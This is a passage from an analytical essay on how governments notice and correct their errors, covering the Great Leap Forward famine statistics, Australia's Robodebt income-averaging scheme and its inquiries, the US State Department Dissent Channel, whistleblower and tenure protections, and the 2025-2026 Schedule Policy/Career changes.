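Better measurement would help most with false reports. In years outside the Great Leap Forward, Meng and colleagues' estimate from weather, soil, land and population accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in provincial harvests. Beijing could have used a similar model, fitted to data from the early 1950s, to see that Shandong had not grown the 50 million tons its officials reported.

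The same model could easily have missed part of the collapse in 1959. It counts all rural residents, including those who had left the fields to make steel, and it would have been fitted to data from years when most of them were farming. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high where the new policies made land and labour less productive. An automated quota based on such a model would be calculated more precisely but would repeat the old mistake of taking too much from the regions where a new policy had done the most damage.

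Software could also shorten the delay. If sensors measured each harvest within days, the government would no longer need two-year-old figures. It would have less reason to fix quotas in advance, because local leaders could not gain by lying about a harvest that Beijing had measured itself. But the designers would still have to let the quota fall when the harvest did, and the ruler would have to accept less grain for his cities and factories.

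Accurate records would have been less welcome where provincial officials were quietly selling grain back and hiding the sales by misreporting the stocks in their granaries. An automated granary would have shown Beijing the withdrawals. Beijing might then have learned of the famine two years earlier, or it might have stopped the withdrawals. Unlike the clerk in the allowance example, the provincial officials kept reporting good harvests while holding back some grain.

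Officials had good reason to be afraid. In 1957 and 1958, just before the famine, the party's Anti-Rightist Campaign punished nearly half a million people, many of them government employees, and criticizing grain procurement was one of the main grounds for punishment. The researchers He and Wu found records of the purge for about 1,400 counties. In counties with more victims, the remaining officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. The effect on deaths was modest. An increase from 55 to 226 victims raised the predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand.

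China therefore had millions of officials, but hardly any were independent. Without that protection, they did not correct the error in time, although some tried. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as Rightists in 1959 and 1960, and by May 1961, 70 per cent of those labels had turned out to be wrong. Bernstein infers that many officials must have refused to take part in the violence or otherwise opposed it.

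## Robodebt: who saw the error and why it ran for more than four years

In July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began recovering welfare debts by the method that the public later called Robodebt. Government lawyers had doubted that the method was lawful before the scheme began. Officials who objected risked little more than their careers, unlike the Chinese officials who risked hard labour if they reported the famine. Australia also had independent courts and a free press, yet the government went on using the method until November 2019.

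Much of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that a new government set up in 2022. It referred six people to the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026). The two inquiries agree on most of the events but disagree about who was dishonest.

### How the software turned honest claims into debts

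Australian law bases unemployment and similar benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who works for half the year can claim help in the other half. Claimants declared their income to Human Services, while employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office as a total for a longer period. Before 2015, Human Services compared the two sets of figures and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, got detailed pay records from the employer.

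Robodebt kept the comparison but removed most of the officer's work. The Royal Commission's own overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes a process with five main steps:

1. The software compared the employer's total with the income that the claimant had declared.
2. If they differed, the department wrote to the claimant and asked for an explanation online.
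3. If the claimant did not reply, accepted the employer's total or could not explain the difference, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had named. This was often the whole financial year.
4. Wherever the averaged income in a fortnight exceeded what a claimant could earn without losing benefit, the software calculated an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the sum of these overpayments, often with a 10 per cent penalty. It could take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or send in debt collectors.

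Suppose that a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, which is A$2,000 in each, and truthfully claims benefits in the 13 fortnights when she has no work. The software assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. The software then calculates that each of her 13 payments was too large by

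0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425.

She receives a demand for A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. Under these rules, anyone who earned more than A$3,900 while off benefits could receive a false debt for the rest of the year.

The same demand would have been correct for a woman who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while she was claiming. The software could not distinguish the two women because their yearly totals were the same, but a few payslips would have shown the difference. Exact employment dates would also have prevented the false debt, because the software would have spread the income over only the 13 fortnights the first woman worked, but employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

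This was a rule error, and it affected so many people because few could correct the figures at step 3. In trials in 2015, about 60 per cent of the people contacted did not respond. The department wrote to some of them at addresses they had left years before. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The debts went back about five years, but the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people the online system had processed had a debt based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

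### The objection that disappeared before Cabinet met

Human Services designed the scheme, but another department, Social Services, was responsible for the law on benefits. In late 2014, Social Services' lawyers advised that a debt based on averaged income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also analysed averaged debts that year and found that just over 95 per cent differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The summary does not give the size of the differences, but the analysis was the right test because it compared the new method with an independent calculation.

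In January 2015 an official drafted an email warning that the plan "fundamentally changes the assessment of income within the social security system". Colleagues later toned the wording down, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The objection still reached Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, who in February received a brief stating that the plan would need new legislation. He signed the brief on 20 February and told the departments to work on the necessary changes.

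Senior officials thought that a plan requiring legislation was less likely to go ahead, because the Senate might reject it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Human Services that without a new law it could not change how it calculated income. On 27 February, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two of Wilson's colleagues that the revised plan would not use averaging, although it still did. The submission to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging. It falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change, and it said that no legislation was needed. The committee approved the submission.

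The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services. It rejected his claim that he had expected officers to investigate each case before resorting to averaging. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, but the plan called for about 867,000 in three years, so only automatic averaging could deliver the promised savings.

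The Royal Commission had concluded that he deliberately misled Cabinet as well. The anti-corruption commission was not satisfied that he had, because colleagues may have persuaded him by then that the existing law was sufficient. Officers had long used averaging as a last resort after a full investigation, and his colleagues saw no difference in principle between that and using it when a claimant had failed to answer a letter.

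Withnell's behaviour fits Prendergast's model of yes men. His superior frightened her staff so much that few would bring her bad news. She told Social Services that Morrison wanted a scheme that needed no new law. Morrison denied saying this, and none of the officials who testified to the anti-corruption commission had heard it from him. Officials may therefore have rewritten the submission to satisfy a wish the minister never expressed.

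The inquiries also disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he should have asked why a plan that needed legislation in February no longer needed it in March. The anti-corruption commission cleared him because the plan was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission and, in its view, a minister had to be able to trust the departments' checks. If the anti-corruption commission is right, Cabinet could catch only the problems that the departments disclosed.

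### What staff, claimants and the press reported

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw the error in individual files. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", and she called this fraud. She then went to her assistant director and director. Coade (2024) quotes her as saying she had thought the decision-makers did not understand how the system worked in practice and would put it on hold once she explained.

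In January 2017 Taylor wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, to tell her she was being "misled", as reported in The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*. On the same day Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor retired in the middle of that year. Because she had written to Campbell directly, her warning was not weakened on its way up the hierarchy, but it failed when Campbell had to believe it.

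Officers could also do little to limit the harm on their own. Previously, an officer who found a payslip in the file could drop the case, but officers never saw most online debts. In January 2017 an anonymous worker alleged that managers had told staff not to correct mistakes even when staff had the evidence, according to the campaign group GetUp's *Whistleblower*. The share of wrong decisions that staff quietly held back, *h* in the school allowance example, was probably close to zero.

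The public noticed the error quickly. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year. By December newspapers were reporting many cases of plainly wrong debts, as well as a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister to explain the averaging error. The tax office raised concerns about how the department was using its data.

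The government attacked its critics and released information about some claimants who had complained. The Royal Commission called one minister's use of such information an abuse of power. The minister also improved the website and had staff complete a manual step before the software averaged anyone's income. From February to August 2017, the department suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not finished their review, then resumed it. Over the next three financial years, between 52 and 66 per cent of the scheme's debts still relied on averaging.

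During the dispute, the department said that about 80 per cent of its letters had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate. That figure missed every false debt that averaging had produced, because those debts were included in the 80 per cent. The woman in the example would have counted as a success. Finding the true error rate required a comparison with pay records, like the one Human Services had made in 2014.

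### Tribunals that corrected one debt at a time

A claimant could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 rulings between 2016 and 2022 that questioned income averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt and ordered the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records.

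The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal. The department complied in that case but went on averaging everybody else's income, treating an error in the rule as a series of unrelated case errors. It could do this because the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so other claimants never heard of them, and even other tribunal members might not. An appeal would have gone to a higher level, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 a department lawyer advised against appealing another ruling, partly because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

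The 431 rulings were few compared with the hundreds of thousands of people affected. The notices did not explain how the debts were calculated, so claimants had to work out what was wrong before challenging a debt.

### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 that covered the scheme's legality. Officials from Social Services met his staff that month and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that supported averaging as a last resort, and at first sent the Ombudsman only that opinion. When his office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document but falsely said that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet their concerns.

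The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson, the deputy secretary who had insisted in 2015 that the calculation could not change without a new law, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission concluded that Human Services had assured her there would be no averaging, and that she failed to check whether this was true. She would have had to admit that failure to tell the Ombudsman the truth.

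In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems with the scheme but accepted that its rules matched the law and calculated debts accurately from the available information. Like the auditor in the allowance example, he had approved a faulty rule. Ministers cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so this failed check did more harm than no check would have.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was deceived, but his office also had legal powers to demand evidence. The Royal Commission criticised the office for not using those powers fully and for not getting its own legal advice. In March 2019 the office dropped a section on legality from a second report after Human Services told it the legal position was "not uncertain".

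### The lawsuits that ended it

Officials had another good chance to stop the scheme in 2018. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had worried about its legality since early 2017, but her superiors refused her request for outside advice until Carney published an article criticising the scheme. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and debts based on averaging continued for another 15 months. At Human Services, when Renee Leon, who had replaced Campbell, asked about one of Carney's rulings, "Did we make an error?", her chief lawyer told her they had not.

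In February 2019 a claimant named Masterton sued in the Federal Court. Within days Human Services recalculated her debt, hoping that a result of zero would end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the government's legal service about its chances. The service replied in March that averaging could not establish a debt like hers. It recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, but Human Services took five months to send him the papers.

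On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the claimant's pay was steady. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, had sued in June, and barristers now told the department that it had no arguable defence. On 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. It settled Amato's case soon afterwards, with a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

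Other claimants began a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it would lose that case too, and the government promised to repay the money.

### What the error cost

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the scheme actually saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, for a net cost of about A$565 million.

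That figure does not include the latest compensation. The class action led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022, but its lawyers appealed against the original settlement in 2024. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for the harm the scheme caused, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal costs add A$13.5 million, and administration adds up to A$60 million. Together, these amounts would raise the net cost to about A$1.1 billion.

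The government could stop averaging with an announcement, but repairing the damage has taken much longer. The lawyers expect to make the first fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. Some of the harm cannot be repaired. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the scheme pursued them for debts.

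Holding officials to account was also slow. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) examined the conduct of 16 people. The anti-corruption commission at first decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. It reopened the matter after an independent inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. It eventually found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions to its investigators were not admissible in a criminal court.

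### Whether officials helped or got in the way

Robodebt supports the claim that officials notice errors. Lawyers saw the error before the scheme began, and Taylor saw it within months. It is harder to say how many others did, because the Royal Commission cautioned that the staff who gave evidence may not have been typical. Officials also noticed the error mostly through work that automation was removing. Taylor recognised false debts because she handled files, and the 2014 analysis was possible only because staff had worked out the same debts by hand.

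Other officials blocked the message, but few needed to lie to do so. Some feared their superiors, while others did not know the law or left an awkward document in draft. The judge who approved the first class action settlement thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy, and the anti-corruption commission largely agreed. A program that compiled the Cabinet submission from both departments' files might have included the 2014 advice, since career concerns would not have influenced it. But the people who left averaging out of the submission would probably also have instructed the program.

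Robodebt may also make officials look worse than they usually are, because inquiries rarely study errors that officials stopped in time. Social Services came close to stopping the plan in early 2015. If the department had succeeded, there would have been no victims and no Royal Commission, and hardly anyone would have heard of the lawyers who prevented the mistake.

The warnings that failed and those that succeeded differed mainly in what the people behind them could force the government to do.

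| Source of the warning | Part of the executive? | What it could force the government to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and lawyers in the two departments | Yes | Nothing |
| Ombudsman | Yes, but independent of the departments | Hand over evidence |
| Appeals tribunal | Yes, but independent of the departments | Decide one claimant's case again |
| Press and welfare groups | No | Nothing |
| Claimants in the Federal Court | No | Defend averaging before a judge or give it up |

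The press and welfare groups, which were outside the executive, described the error accurately but won only improvements to the process. The Solicitor-General, a government lawyer inside the executive, added little to what Clayton Utz had written a year earlier, but his opinion had an effect because the government was being sued and would soon have to answer in public. The decisive pressure therefore came from outside the executive.

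Australia has since tried to strengthen its internal checks. In 2024 a new tribunal replaced the old one. It must publish rulings with significant legal conclusions and tell ministers about systemic faults, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou believes such a tribunal would have taken up the problem by March 2017, though he concedes the department could have tried to avoid a ruling by settling. By February 2026 the government had also put into effect the Royal Commission's recommendation to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals.

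These reforms depend on the government obeying tribunals and courts. A ruler who had seized power might keep an appeals system that corrected individual debts, since Robodebt continued despite hundreds of such corrections. He would have much more reason to abolish a court that could declare the whole method unlawful.

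## Dissent channels, whistleblowing and protection from dismissal

When a Robodebt compliance officer warned the head of her department in writing, she was using what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining (voice). People who feel loyal to an organisation complain for longer before they give up on it.

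A government learns much more when officials object (voice) than when they resign (exit). A minister can tell from a resignation that somebody is unhappy, but often not which rule is wrong, and the person who noticed the problem is gone. Hirschman also worried that the people who care most about quality leave first. On the Nigerian railways, the customers who minded the bad service most switched to lorries, so the managers stopped hearing from the people most likely to complain.

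People are also easily discouraged from speaking up, because they take the risk and others get most of the benefit. Many governments have therefore set up channels for disagreement and passed laws to protect people who use them.

### When it is worth speaking up

An official who weighs up whether to report an error will speak if

*p* × *G* > *r* × *C*,

where *p* is the amount by which her report raises the chance of a repair, *G* is what the repair is worth to her, *r* is the chance that someone punishes her for speaking, and *C* is what the punishment would cost her. Few people do this sum, but most have a rough sense of each quantity.

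The table applies it to the clerk in the allowance example, with invented numbers measured in months of her salary. In the first three rows, she would give up two months' pay to see the 6,000 pupils get their allowance back, and losing her job would cost her twelve months' pay.

| Situation | *p* | *G* | *r* | *C* | *p* × *G* | *r* × *C* | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, and the ministry listens | 0.3 | 2 | 0.02 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.24 | Speaks |
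| Unprotected, and the ministry listens | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Stays silent |
| Protected, but the ministry rarely listens | 0.05 | 2 | 0.02 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.24 | Stays silent |
| Unprotected, but lives are at stake | 0.3 | 30 | 0.2 | 12 | 9 | 2.4 | Speaks |
| Lives are at stake, and the ruler imprisons critics | 0.3 | 30 | 0.5 | 200 | 9 | 100 | Stays silent |

If the ministry listens, the clerk will speak up about the allowance only if her chance of punishment is below 5 per cent. Officials who report ordinary mistakes therefore need the most protection, since an official may take a large risk to save lives but is unlikely to take one to correct a faulty database entry. Protection also does no good if nobody has to read her report.

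A state can learn of an error from a single official. If 100 officials see the same error and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If fear cuts each official's chance to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent. It may fall further in practice, because officials who see a colleague lose her job tend to go quiet together.

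### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The best-known channel for disagreement inside a government began with a protest against the invasion of Cambodia, which President Richard Nixon announced in April 1970. Twenty American diplomats condemned the invasion in a letter to the secretary of state, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association. Nixon telephoned a senior State Department official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers. They kept their jobs but came under intense pressure to keep quiet, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023).

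In February 1971 the US State Department told its officers that they could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", but at first nobody was required to act on these statements. A staff group called the Open Forum objected, and in April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for acting on the messages.

Any US citizen employed by the State Department may use its dissent channel to disagree with a substantive policy. The department has promised "serious, high-level review, and response" (Congressional Research Service, 2017). An older version of its *Foreign Affairs Manual* required ambassadors to forward dissents promptly and protect the writers from reprisal. Messages sent through the channel bypass most of the hierarchy, which is the remedy Downs recommended for distorted reports.

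Few diplomats use the State Department's Dissent Channel. The department received just over 200 messages between 1971 and 1995, or about eight a year, according to internal sources cited by the Congressional Research Service. The number depends heavily on who is in power. Diplomats sent a record 28 in 1977 under President Carter, who is generally agreed to have encouraged dissent, or at least not to have stigmatised it. In one year under President Reagan they sent five. *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, by the journalist Kai Bird for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, gives both annual figures. Many officers told Bird that they were afraid to use the channel. It existed under both presidents, so a formal promise of protection was evidently not enough to make officers feel safe using it.

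Some well-known messages had little visible effect on policy:

- In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, sent a telegram from 20 American officials who condemned their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon went on supporting Pakistan, and Blood lost his post.
- In January 2017 more than 1,000 people signed a cable against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, as FedScoop's *Gov Actually Episode 7* mentions. The White House press secretary told the signers to accept the policy or leave. Within days a federal judge suspended the ban in a lawsuit brought by two states.
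- In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The secretary of state read and answered the message, and the government announced evacuation flights the next day, although it had been planning them already. Kabul fell a month later.

These messages became public, often because somebody leaked them in frustration, so they may make the channel look less useful than it is. A dissent that quietly changed a minor policy would probably still be secret. The Foreign Service Journal defends the secrecy because it lets diplomats write candidly and stops either side from using a dissent as a political weapon. But secrecy also removes the kind of outside pressure that finally ended Robodebt.

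A government can also set up a channel mainly for show. The magazine's 2011 article accused the Nixon administration of advertising the Dissent Channel to improve its own reputation. Hirschman had noticed that under the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed on as the government's recognised doubters, and colleagues learned to predict and discount their objections.

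In *Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed the dissent channels at six federal agencies. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, though some had used them without suffering any. The group found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy. Some agencies had only a procedure for submitting a dissent, while others also had one for resolving it.

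A more routine procedure may catch more mistakes. State Department officials who draft a document must consult the other offices concerned and report any objection to the officers who approve it. They must then settle the disagreement or send it higher. Under a rule like this, the objector risks little because objecting is part of her job. In Australia, an equally strict rule might have kept the lawyers' objection in the Robodebt submission to Cabinet.

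Diplomats who argue against a policy and lose must still defend it in public. The State Department tells those who can't that they may consider resigning, which in Hirschman's terms is exit after voice has failed.

### Inspectors general, whistleblower law and tenure

The Dissent Channel covers disagreements about policy. American law treats wrongdoing separately, and two laws that Congress passed in 1978 still provide most of the protection. One put inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct, into many federal agencies. The other, the Civil Service Reform Act, reorganised the protection of federal employees.

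A federal employee can report wrongdoing to her agency's inspector general, who must normally keep her name confidential. The agency's head cannot normally stop an investigation and has to pass the inspector general's regular reports to Congress. But inspectors general are only partly independent, because the president can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons.

She can also go to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers and can require the head of her agency to look into what she reported. The law covers evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious danger to the public, but generally not a lawful policy that an employee merely thinks is mistaken. The clerk in the allowance example might not clearly fit either category, because a badly written line of code is unlikely to be a crime and she might struggle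 to show that it was gross mismanagement.

Tenure, or protection from dismissal without good cause, is broader than whistleblower protection because it doesn't depend on what an official has reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that most career employees who have served long enough have a right to notice before their agency removes them, and can appeal if it does to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body that works much like a court.

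Other countries put more weight on a duty to speak. In Britain, a ministry's top official must ask the minister for a written order before carrying out a spending decision that the official thinks is improper or poor value. Ministers can still proceed, but they can't later claim that nobody warned them. Australian law requires the public service to give ministers frank and honest advice, but this duty doesn't specify when an official must formally object. Andrew Podger, a former senior public servant who examined officials' legal duties for the Robodebt inquiry, called the scheme "a truly terrible story of maladministration", according to the summary of Podger's *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

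| Arrangement | Who may use it | Who must answer | What protects the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent Channel | US citizens employed by the State Department | Policy Planning Staff | A departmental rule against reprisal |
| Inspector general | Employees and the public | The inspector, who decides whether to investigate | Confidentiality and a ban on reprisal |
| US whistleblower law | Most career employees with evidence of wrongdoing | Office of Special Counsel | An outside investigation, which can lead to the reversal of a punishment |
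| Duty of candid advice | Officials who advise ministers | The minister, who may reject the advice | Usually only tenure |
| US tenure | Career employees with enough service | Merit Systems Protection Board | Reinstatement and back pay |

### Evidence that protection works

The Merit Systems Protection Board has surveyed federal employees about wrongdoing for decades. In 1992, about 18 per cent said they had recently seen wrongdoing, and about half of those had reported it. By 2010, the share who had seen wrongdoing had fallen to about 11 per cent. In both years, roughly a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them.

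These are the employees' own accounts, and some may have mistaken ordinary criticism for revenge. But an official decides whether to speak based on the punishment she expects. In the earliest surveys, the most common reason employees gave for keeping silent was that they didn't expect anybody to correct the problem, so a low *p* had apparently deterred more of them than a high *r*.

Most research on civil service protection suggests that it improves performance. In a 2000 study of 35 developing countries, James Rauch and Peter Evans found that officials performed better where governments hired them on merit. In Brazil, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco studied towns where the mayor's party had narrowly won or lost an election. When a new party took office, it replaced more of the school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. However, Moreira and Pérez found that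 after the US government introduced hiring exams in 1883, staff turnover in customs houses fell but the cost of collecting revenue did not.

All three studies concern hiring or turnover more than protection from dismissal, and none counted how many mistakes officials reported. They suggest that stable, competent staff often do better work, but they do not show that tenure makes people speak up. The best evidence for that claim is still self-reports from frightened officials.

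### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025 the US government has weakened several of these protections. That month Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice and reasons the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

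In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers reply to its survey, so he punished her for a report in which the bureau had corrected its own error.

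In the same summer, hundreds of staff at the National Institutes of Health, including scientists, published a letter criticising the agency's cuts to research. Its director disputed much of the letter but called respectful dissent productive and met some of the signers. When staff at the Environmental Protection Agency published a similar letter, the agency suspended about 140 of the signers within days and later dismissed several.

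The largest legal change is a new job category called Schedule Policy/Career, for career officials whose work influences policy. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the federal government, issued the final rule in February 2026. On 3 June Trump moved about 8,000 employees into the category, far fewer than the 50,000 originally estimated. Their agencies can now dismiss them at will, and they can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. They also can't challenge the reclassification, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

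Nick Bednar, a law professor who opposes the change, reports in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) that the list of jobs contains more than 4,800 positions, some of which several people share. OPM's director said that 97 per cent were at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. The list includes 137 positions from the White House budget office, which has 518 employees, but only 81 from the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000. Many of the jobs involve management, but the list also includes epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Government lawyers were the first people to object to Robodebt, and, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*, the list includes attorneys who decide whether an agency's actions are legal.

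According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's broad definition of a policy job can include "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals. This breadth matters for error correction because the people who do that work could spot a mistake before it reaches the public.

Whistleblowers in the new category have also lost their outside investigator. OPM (2026) states that the ban on retaliation remains but that each agency will now enforce it among its own staff. An official who accuses her agency of punishing her must ask that same agency to investigate, although she can still sue in federal court. The Department of Veterans Affairs took a similar approach after 2017, using an internal office meant to protect whistleblowers. Two years later, the department's inspector general found that the office had not done enough to protect them from retaliatory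 investigations.

The June order also tells agencies to set up a separate bonus pool for these employees. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* presents the bonuses as a reward for outstanding work, and they may encourage some. But officials who can lose their jobs for annoying their superiors have a second reason to become Prendergast's yes men if pleasing those superiors can also earn them a bonus.

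### Who protects the protectors

The courts are still deciding how much of this is lawful, and none had blocked Schedule Policy/Career by mid-November 2026. Unions and advocacy groups have brought several lawsuits against it, arguing that the president has stretched the legal definition of a policy job and taken away tenure without a fair hearing. In one case, brought by a group that defends whistleblowers, seven affected people asked to give evidence under pseudonyms. The government opposed the request, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*.

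The administration has also dismissed some career officials by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution instead of using the civil service laws. One was Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of an FBI director Trump had fired. The government first argued that only the Merit Systems Protection Board could hear her case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). The judge disagreed, and in October 2026 he ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay. In December a court let a dismissed immigration judge pursue a similar challenge (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

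Comey waited 15 months for that ruling. Back pay lowers the eventual cost of a dismissal, *C*, but an official with a mortgage may still keep quiet if she has to live without a salary for more than a year.

The independence of the Merit Systems Protection Board, to which some employees can still appeal, is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the decision, which overruled a 1935 precedent. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) lists the board among the bodies whose protection is now uncertain, and the Court had already let Trump dismiss board members. The right to appeal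 protects officials less if the president can replace the people who hear their appeals.

It is too early to tell whether officials now speak up less. In October 2026 a group of former national security officials asked the State Department's acting inspector general to investigate news reports that the department had asked diplomats up for promotion how they voted. The department denied the reports, according to *The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate* (The Steady State, 2026).

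### The case for easier dismissal

Supporters of Schedule Policy/Career defend it on democratic grounds, arguing that officials who cannot be removed can frustrate the voters' choice of president without ever facing an election. Americans for Prosperity's *OPM's Final "Schedule Policy/Career" Rule is Published* (2026) warns that such officials can come to act as a "Fourth Branch" of government. OPM cites resistance to the president's policies as a main reason for the rule. It wants agencies to be able to remove people who are "intentionally subverting Presidential directives" (quoted in Holtzman Vogel's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*, 2026).

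They also argue that protection from dismissal makes it too hard to remove employees for misconduct or poor performance. According to figures the White House cites, only about two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a seriously poor performer. Two-thirds of senior executives report that their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers. Noah Peters, an OPM adviser, told reporters that an agency shouldn't need "layers of appeals and proceedings" to discipline someone, according to FEDmanager. The order requires agencies to fill the jobs on merit, without regard to party.

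This argument also has force for error correction. Officials sometimes cause an error and then hide it. In 2014 it emerged that staff at a veterans' hospital in Phoenix had concealed how long patients were waiting for care. Tenure protected the managers responsible as well as the doctors who exposed them. If a state can't remove people who falsify its records, it will keep receiving false ones. And an official who quietly refuses an order because she thinks it mistaken may be wrong herself, and voters can't overrule her.

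The supporters are probably right that removal is too slow. But an agency could speed up appeals and still leave whistleblower complaints to an outside investigator, since taking that investigator away does little to remove poor performers. The survey figures also reflect only what supervisors believe, and some of them may never have tried to dismiss anyone. A rule that lets an agency dismiss an obstructive official without proving anything also lets it dismiss one who has pointed out a mistake, and few people outside the agency could tell the two cases apart.

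The democratic argument is strongest for an elected president who can lose the next election. It does not support a ruler who has seized power, because no voters chose the policies his officials might obstruct.

### Fewer people left to protect

Such a ruler could avoid the dispute by replacing his officials with software. Fear of dismissal would not silence an AI system, though whether it would report wrongdoing depends on how its makers trained it. But the ruler could change its instructions or switch to another model, and no board would hear an appeal.

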